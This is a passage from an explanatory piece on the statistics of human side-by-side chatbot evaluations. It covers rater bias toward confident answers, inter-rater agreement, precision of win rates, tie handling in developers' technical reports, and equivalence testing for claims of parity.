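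Being more factually correct scored 0.11, hardly more than being more confident. But the language model that labelled correctness may have favored confident answers, and strong chatbots may write answers that are both confident and correct, so these votes can't be used to separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness.

The effect of a confident tone has held up in newer work, though it looks modest. Park and colleagues' experiment used moral explanations, which are very different from ordinary chatbot questions, where a rater could check a fact. These studies can't show whether the effect has shrunk since 2023, because no two of them measured the same thing.

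### Does confidence carry information?

*Wrong with Confidence*, a study from late 2026, suggests that a confident tone is only a weak sign that a chatbot's answer is right. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. If a rater compared a random right answer with a random wrong one from this study, chose the less hedged one, and tossed a coin when both or neither were hedged, they would pick the right answer about 57% of the time.

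An answer can gain people's trust without words like "definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people difficult trivia questions with the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...".

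The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so a hedge there is weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure. Raters may therefore penalize cautious answers less in a side-by-side test in Japanese than in the same test in English.

### When hedging helps

Well-placed hedges can help people decide when to accept what an AI system says. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers hedged exactly the turns in a joint task where the system was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, they hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and the changes in acceptance weren't significant.

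Being able to search the web doesn't remove the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and let them search the web. Some participants also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. None of these displays reliably made people's final answers more accurate, and showing uncertainty for each step made people search less. The researchers deliberately kept uncertainty scores that were too low on wrong answers, as they often are in practice, so the displays may have given people little useful information. The displays also used bars and colors, and people may react differently to hedges in words.

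According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges in a model's answers made people's own answers more accurate. The hedges also made people less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. In a side-by-side test, raters could therefore vote against a hedged answer even if it would serve the user better.

Readers differ in how they react to uncertainty. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment with science news in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect, but readers who said they liked to hear about it trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed it. If chatbot raters differ in the same way, hedging will lower their agreement even when it doesn't change the win rate.

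### Agreeing on the wrong answer

When most raters trust a confident answer that is wrong, they will agree with one another on the wrong choice. Suppose one answer to a factual question is confident but wrong, and the other is cautious but right. Raters who spot the mistake choose the cautious answer, and the rest choose the confident one.

| Raters who spot the mistake | Two raters agree | Majority of three picks the right answer |
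|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 22% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 97% |

Agreement is the same whether 10% or 90% of raters spot the error. If giving raters more time raises the share from 10% to 30%, their verdicts improve but agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.58. An evaluator who judges the change by the agreement score will conclude that the extra time made the evaluation worse. When most raters miss the error, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong answer.

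Correcting for chance doesn't remove agreement that arises because a confident tone misleads most raters in the same way. Suppose one chatbot gives a confident wrong answer on half the prompts, the other does so on the remaining half, and 10% of raters spot the mistake each time. If the other 90% prefer the wrong answer, kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement on the usual scale.

Hosking and colleagues' own agreement scores warrant the same caution. In the experiment with 900 answers, AC1 (the coefficient that assumes only some ratings are guesses) ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which they describe as good agreement. But if each rater had marked a random 15% of answers as factually wrong, AC1 would have been 0.66. The majority verdict of four such raters, with a 2–2 split counted as half an error, would give an error rate of 6%, the same as the average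 in the published results. The comparison is rough because the researchers calculated AC1 from a separate set of repeated ratings. The raters weren't necessarily guessing, but a score of 0.64 is no evidence that they could tell which answers were wrong.

More ratings of the same kind won't reveal a mistake that raters share. An evaluator can instead include answers with known factual errors, some worded confidently and some cautiously, and count how many errors of each kind raters catch. Asking raters how sure they are is less useful. In an experiment with 1,364 people reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers together with its stated confidence appeared to make people substantially more confident.

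## When disagreeing raters can still rank two systems

Raters who disagree about half the time can still produce a win rate precise enough to rank two systems. Even close agreement doesn't guarantee that raters are right, since they can all make the same mistake.

Suppose that on each of 4,000 prompts, 55% of a large pool of raters prefer system A's answer, and one randomly drawn rater judges each prompt. If a second randomly drawn rater also judged each prompt, the two would agree about 50.5% of the time, and kappa would be about 0. Yet A's measured win rate would be close to 55%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The standard error is the typical gap between a measured rate and the rate from an unlimited number of similar prompts and raters. A's 5-point lead over an even split is more than six times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

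A single verdict here is hardly better than a coin toss, but random errors favor A on some prompts and B on others, so they nearly cancel out over thousands of prompts. Adding prompts doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. If the raters prefer A only because its answers are longer, another 40,000 prompts will give 55% again, with a smaller standard error.

### New prompts or new raters

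An evaluator with money for more ratings can spend it on new prompts or on more raters for the old ones. The effect on precision follows from one formula:

variance of the mean score = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / raters per prompt) / number of prompts

The standard error is the square root of this variance. A win for A counts as 1 and a loss as 0, ties are left out, and p is again the share of the pool that prefers A's answer to a prompt. The between-prompt variance measures how much p changes from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much raters differ on the same prompt.

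The two variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is A's overall win rate. Kappa is the between-prompt variance divided by m(1 − m), so the formula can also take this form:

variance of the win rate = m(1 − m) × [kappa + (1 − kappa) / raters per prompt] / number of prompts

Adding prompts shrinks the whole expression, while adding raters per prompt shrinks only the part due to disagreement. The table shows several ways to divide 12,000 ratings among prompts when the two systems are equally popular and kappa is 0.3.

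| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.46 points |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.58 points |
| 2,400 | 5 | 0.68 points |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.95 points |

With 4,000 prompts, adding raters cannot reduce the standard error below 0.43 points, about what one rater on each of 12,000 prompts would give.

With one rater per prompt, kappa drops out of the formula, so agreement between raters doesn't affect how precise a given win rate is. Higher agreement makes the win rate less precise when several raters judge each prompt, because the extra raters mostly repeat the first rater's choice.

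A new prompt usually costs more than a new rating, since someone has to write it and both systems have to answer it. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as one rating, a fixed budget gives the most precise result with about √(c × (1 − kappa) / kappa) raters per prompt. At a kappa of 0.3, that is about three raters when a prompt costs as much as four ratings. Meta's raters had to hold a conversation to produce each multi-turn prompt, so its choice of three raters may have been sensible. Evaluators also need at least two raters on some prompts to measure agreement, and several on every prompt if they want a dependable verdict on each one.

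The formula helps explain why Touvron and colleagues saw no significant change when they tried five raters instead of three. At a kappa of 0.3, the two extra raters per prompt lower the standard error by only 9%. Adding raters shouldn't change the agreement score either, because it is an average over pairs of raters. The experiment does little to rule out shared biases, since two more people from the same pool probably have the same ones.

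The formula also treats the raters of each prompt as new people, but in practice one person judges many prompts and brings the same habits to all of them. Suppose each rater has their own win rate for system A, and these rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across the pool. If the raters share the work equally, their habits add an error of about 1.2 points to the result with 65 raters, 5 points with four, and 10 points with one. Adding raters reduces this error and adding prompts doesn't, but neither removes a preference that the whole pool shares.

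### The Llama 2 lead over ChatGPT

The largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and lost 32.5%, a lead of 3.5 points. One can calculate the standard error of that lead by scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

1. The mean score is 0.36 − 0.325 = 0.035.
2. The variance of a single verdict is 0.36 + 0.325 − 0.035² = 0.684.
3. Dividing by the 4,173 prompts and taking the square root gives 0.0128, or about 1.3 points.

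The 95% confidence interval for the lead therefore runs from about 1 to 6 points. It is wider than the interval for the win rate alone because the share of losses is also uncertain. The interval doesn't include zero, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

This calculation counts one verdict per prompt. If the published percentages instead count all three ratings separately, and kappa is about 0.3, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points.

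The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they may not be. A person who writes twenty prompts may write several about the same hobby, and a chatbot that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. If the prompts came in groups of twenty, and verdicts within a group had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would rise to 1.8 points and zero would be at the edge of the interval. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many prompts each person wrote.

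Changing the test had a much larger effect. When Meta's team removed Llama 2-Chat's system prompt from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. If ties stayed at 31.5%, its lead grew from 3.5 to 19.5 percentage points.

Most of the rise came from single-turn prompts, where the win rate went from 36% to nearly 49%. If both runs used the same prompts, the win rate on multi-turn prompts rose only to about 40%. Perhaps the standing instructions helped less there because the earlier turns of a conversation already indicated what kind of answer ChatGPT should give.

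It's unclear which of the two runs is fairer. In one, both chatbots got the same system prompt, but Meta had written it for its own model. In the other, ChatGPT had no system prompt, as it would for a programmer who didn't write one. Llama 2-Chat came out ahead in both runs, but its lead was so small that a system prompt written for ChatGPT might have removed it.

The choice of prompts matters in the same way. Touvron and colleagues found that ChatGPT did better on language assistance and Llama 2-Chat on factual questions, so a prompt set with more requests for language help could have put ChatGPT ahead. They warn that different prompts or instructions could give different results. They also tested only one version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and the result doesn't carry over to later versions.

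### Clear rankings from raters who disagreed

Before Llama 2 appeared, researchers had found that low agreement can coexist with a clear ranking. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) compared ten chatbots that are now only of historical interest. Crowdworkers saw two replies to the same prompt and chose the better one or a tie. They earned one cent per comparison and took about a minute to make ten. At least three people judged each pair of replies, and most prompt sets had 200 prompts.

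Lee and colleagues found that agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was between 0.1 and 0.5, which they call "seemingly unacceptably low". They could still rank systems with statistical significance, and Blender and DialoGPT generally did significantly better than the rest.

Some of the systems were far apart in quality, which made them easier to rank. When a user asked for help understanding morality, one chatbot replied that it worked hard in a factory every day, and another that it was thinking of buying a new bedroom set. With 200 prompts, three raters per prompt, a kappa of 0.3 and no ties, a lead has a standard error of about 5 points, so only leads of 10 points or more can be clearly distinguished from chance. A lead of 3.5 points would usually go undetected.

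Lee and colleagues rejected one of their own results, in which raters preferred a weaker system, ConvAI2, to Blender by 2% on one set of prompts. The team reread the replies and found 54 cases in which a rater had chosen the clearly worse one. Seven raters made all 54 choices, and their average kappa with other raters was negative. These seven had probably been clicking at random, though the team acknowledges that a few of the roughly one thousand raters could look this bad by chance.

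Removing careless raters is reasonable, but the team went looking for them here because it found a result peculiar. A team that checks for carelessness only after surprising results will keep careless ratings that happen to favor the expected winner. Applying a rule fixed in advance to every comparison avoids this. The team also didn't need careless raters to explain this result, because a lead of 2 points on 200 prompts is well within random error.

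The ranking also depended on the prompts. DialoGPT came first on several sets of single messages, but when prompts included earlier turns of a conversation, it fell behind Controllable, a system it had beaten on those sets. Hiring more raters for the single-message sets would have made DialoGPT's first place there look more certain without revealing this reversal.

### When a new rater pool reorders the models

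Changing the rater pool is another way to look for shared biases. In the MultiPref data, Jha found that crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in the same order, then asked how much of that stability was due to chance.

Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbors in the ranking swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts varies more than a single shift, and had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest neighbors were 0.8 points apart and kept their order, but if shifts follow a bell curve, they had a 38% chance of swapping.

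Jha extended the calculation to longer rankings by spacing more models evenly across the same range of win rates, about 20 points. The last column gives the published probabilities, and the column before it gives values calculated from the same gaps and standard deviation.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair of neighbors swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
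|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

The probability of at least one swap rises quickly because a longer ranking has more gaps between neighbors, and the gaps are smaller. Twenty models form nineteen neighboring pairs, each with a one in three chance of swapping, so at least one swap is very likely.

The calculation assumes that each model's shift is independent of the others and follows a bell curve, that shifts are as large for new models as for these six, and that the models are evenly spaced. Jha points out that real rankings bunch more tightly, which would make swaps more likely. If the shifts aren't independent, swaps could be more or less likely. For example, if experts dislike long answers, all the wordy models will fall together, keeping their order among themselves but changing places with the terse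 ones.

Jha supports the extrapolation with a match between two figures that is probably a coincidence. Resampling the real comparisons and recomputing both rankings displaced at least one model 28% of the time, which matches the 0.28 in the table. But the table's figure assumes that every gap is 4 points, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. The closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so redoing the table's calculation with the real gaps must give at least 38%, and it gives roughly 60% if the pairs are independent. Jha's warning still holds, because the corrected figure is higher.

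Some of the shift would have occurred even between two pools with identical tastes, because each pool had only two raters per comparison. Under the tie-breaking rule Jha used for the ranking, the pools chose opposite winners in 29.8% of comparisons, and in another 15.1% only one pool called a tie. If those differences had helped and hurt models at random, and each model appeared in a third of the comparisons, the standard deviation of the shifts would have been about 1 point. The actual standard deviation was 1.9, which suggests that the two pools favor somewhat different models, although six models are too few to say by how much.

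The event in the table is also mild, since a reader loses very little if two models 1 point apart trade ninth and tenth place. The same swap at the top, though, changes which company can claim to have the best model. The 1.9-point shift itself is the useful figure for comparing two systems, and it is more than half of Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT. Meta used different raters and models, so its shift might have been a different size.

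### How recent technical reports compare models

Developers of downloadable models still compare them with commercial systems, often describing the tests in less detail than Meta did in 2023. *GLM-4.5* (2025) comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai, *Command A* (2025) from the Canadian company Cohere, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from DeepSeek. *QUEST* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web and writes research reports.

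| Source | Compared with | Prompts or tasks | Raters | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5*, coding | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52 | experts, number not given | shown separately |
| *Command A* | one fixed competitor per evaluation | 800 | about 65 per evaluation | half a win |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, everyday and business writing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | over 3,100 | not described | shown separately |
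| *DeepSeek-V4*, office tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | blind to the models' names, number not given | added to wins |
| *QUEST* | OpenAI's and Google's research agents | 100 | four | none, since raters ranked the reports |

The sources for this table's human comparisons with named commercial systems give neither a confidence interval nor an agreement score beside the results. Readers can often work out a rough interval, and the results then look very different from one another.

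GLM-4.5 won 40.4% of the coding tasks against Claude Sonnet 4, tied 9.6% and lost 50.0%, a deficit of 9.6 points. With 52 tasks, the standard error is 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from a deficit of 35 points to a lead of 16. The paper calls this "competitive capability", but the sample is too small to support or contradict that. When two models completed a task equally well, the team compared how reliably they called their tools and how many tokens they used, so a model may have won some tasks without completing them any better.

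Z.ai also tested GLM-4.5 in ordinary chat on 660 prompts, comparing it only with downloadable models. One person scored all the models' answers in a batch from 0 to 10, which according to the paper was meant to reduce differences between individual tastes. Using one person makes the scores more consistent, but it also makes agreement impossible to measure and lets that person's taste affect the result on every prompt in the batch. In English, GLM-4.5 averaged 8.66 and DeepSeek-R1 8.62, a gap that a second person with slightly different tastes could easily reverse.

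In DeepSeek's writing test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1%. With more than 3,100 prompts, the margin of error on that lead is only about 3 points. Random error can't explain a 28.6-point lead, so the result's usefulness depends on who rated the texts and what they were looking for. The paper labels the test an internal evaluation and doesn't describe the raters. If they were used to DeepSeek's style or had helped train it, the large sample wouldn't correct for any resulting bias.

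The outcome also depended on the opponent and the prompts. On the hardest creative writing prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 52.0% to 45.9%. DeepSeek published this loss itself, and readers would not have guessed it from the results against Gemini.

The paper reports that DeepSeek's model outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on the office tasks, with a "non-loss rate" (wins plus ties) of 63%. Ties count for both sides, so this measure makes either model look better. Llama 2-Chat's non-loss rate against ChatGPT was 67.5%, and ChatGPT's against Llama 2-Chat was 64%. With 30 office tasks, 63% is 19 tasks, and the confidence interval runs from about 46% to 78%.

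How ties are counted matters most when they are common. Only about 3% of comparisons in DeepSeek's writing test were ties, but when the company compared its new model with its previous one on 956 search questions, 61.5% were ties. The new model won 28.1% of those comparisons and lost 10.4%. Its win rate is therefore 28% of all comparisons, 59% if each tie counts as half a win, and 73% if ties are excluded.

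Cohere's method is better documented. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, marked common failures, and then chose between the two on a five-option scale, with the order shuffled. Hosking and colleagues found that looking for specific errors first can change how people judge an answer overall. Cohere merged slight and strong preferences when counting wins, and reports that using the full scale would not have changed the ranking of models. On 800 prompts, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is up to 3.5 points if each prompt supplies one verdict. With about 65 raters, any one person's habits have little effect on the result.

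In the test of research agents, OpenAI's had an average rank of 1.83, Google's 2.09 and QUEST 2.29, where 1 is best. QUEST trails Google's agent "by only 0.20", according to the paper. How likely that gap is to be chance depends on how much the four raters agreed. If the top three places were close to random, the difference between two agents' ranks on one task would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. I assume here that each rater ranked the agents on all 100 tasks. If the four raters always gave identical rankings, the standard error of the gap would be 0.14, and a gap of 0.20 could easily be chance. If their rankings were unrelated, the standard error would be 0.07, and Google's agent was probably better. An agreement score would show where between these extremes the test fell.

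Some developers no longer use people for the comparison that matters most to their claim. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) presents a model for very long texts. Three human raters compared the model with two downloadable ones, while the language model GPT-4.1 judged it against Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human raters called more ties when differences were subtle, which slightly lowered the model's win rate. This test doesn't show whether people would prefer the model to the two commercial ones.

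Two recent papers on specialized tasks show that fuller reporting takes little space. *ActReview* (2026), on generating peer reviews, describes 200 items, each judged by two graduate-level raters with reviewing experience. It states that a tie counts as half a win and that the two scores are averaged when raters disagree, and it reports 93% raw agreement. That description omits the share of judgments in each category, so readers can't correct the 93% for chance.

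In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), law students and graduate researchers compared simulated judges' questions. The team counted opposite choices by two raters as a tie in its main win rate, but the paper's table lists these disagreements separately from ordinary ties, so readers can score them differently. The order of the models hardly changed when the team calculated a win rate that gives no credit for ties.

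### Why "no significant difference" isn't parity

When a downloadable model does about as well as a commercial one, its developer will want to claim the two are equally good. The usual evidence is that their win rates are close and the difference isn't statistically significant. But a nonsignificant result only means the test didn't detect a difference. A small test will miss most differences, so a developer hoping to find none has a better chance with 50 prompts than with 5,000.

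In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 4.8 on 28.5% of comparisons (95% interval 21.3% to 35.9%) and Claude to Gemini on 26.4% (19.3% to 34.2%). The paper describes this as "near parity". The width of the intervals suggests about 140 comparisons, which would put the 95% interval for Gemini's 2.1-point lead at roughly 10 points behind to 14 points ahead. The two may well be equal, but the data are almost as consistent with a substantial lead for either.

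To support a claim of parity, an evaluator has to decide before the test how large a lead still counts as equal, for example 5 points in either direction. The claim holds if the whole confidence interval for the lead falls inside those limits. Statisticians call this an equivalence test and usually use a 90% interval.

For Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, the 90% interval for the lead is 1.4 to 5.6 points. With limits of 5 points the test narrowly fails to show parity, and with limits of 10 points it succeeds. The lead is statistically significant either way, so two systems can differ significantly and still be close enough to count as equal. The evaluator therefore has to choose the limits before seeing the result, because afterwards it is easy to pick limits that the result satisfies.

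Meta's abstract makes a more modest claim, that its models "may be a suitable substitute" for commercial ones. That claim only requires Llama 2-Chat to be not much worse than ChatGPT. The lower end of its interval is above zero, so it easily meets that standard for these prompts and raters, and for this version of ChatGPT with Meta's system prompt.

Showing that two systems are about equal takes a large test. If they are equal and raters call a tie on 30% of prompts, an evaluator needs about 2,400 prompts for an 80% chance that the 90% interval for the difference between win and loss rates stays within 5 points of zero, and about 600 for it to stay within 10. With 52 tasks and as few ties as Z.ai found, even equal numbers of wins and losses would leave an interval of 22 points on either side of zero.

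### What readers need to check the claim

To do the arithmetic, readers need the number of prompts, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the rule for combining several ratings into one verdict. They also need a confidence interval for one system's lead over the other, not only for each win rate, and a note on whether it accounts for repeated ratings of the same prompt and for prompts by the same writer. If more than one person rated each prompt, readers also need the agreement score, the raw agreement and the share of ratings in each category to judge how much the extra ratings added.

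None of that would have revealed the effect of ChatGPT's system prompt. To catch such errors, readers need the exact version of each model, the test date, the system prompts and the length limits. The date matters because companies change and withdraw their models. *QUEST* names the model versions behind the two commercial agents and explains that the agents no longer offered the models used in earlier studies, so nobody can repeat those studies exactly.

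Readers also need to know who chose the prompts and whether the developer's staff had seen them while building the model. They need to know how many raters there were, how many prompts each one judged, where the raters came from, and whether any had helped train either system. These facts about the raters, and the exact wording of the question they were asked, affect errors that a larger sample can't remove. If the two systems' responses differed much in length or formatting, it would also help to report a style-adjusted win rate beside the ordinary one.

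Publishing the prompts, the answers and each person's ratings would cover most of this list and let others rate the same answers again. Privacy concerns or a wish to keep prompts secret for reuse may prevent this. Z.ai published its 52 coding tasks with a full record of every run, so readers can check its verdicts on GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 against what the two models did.
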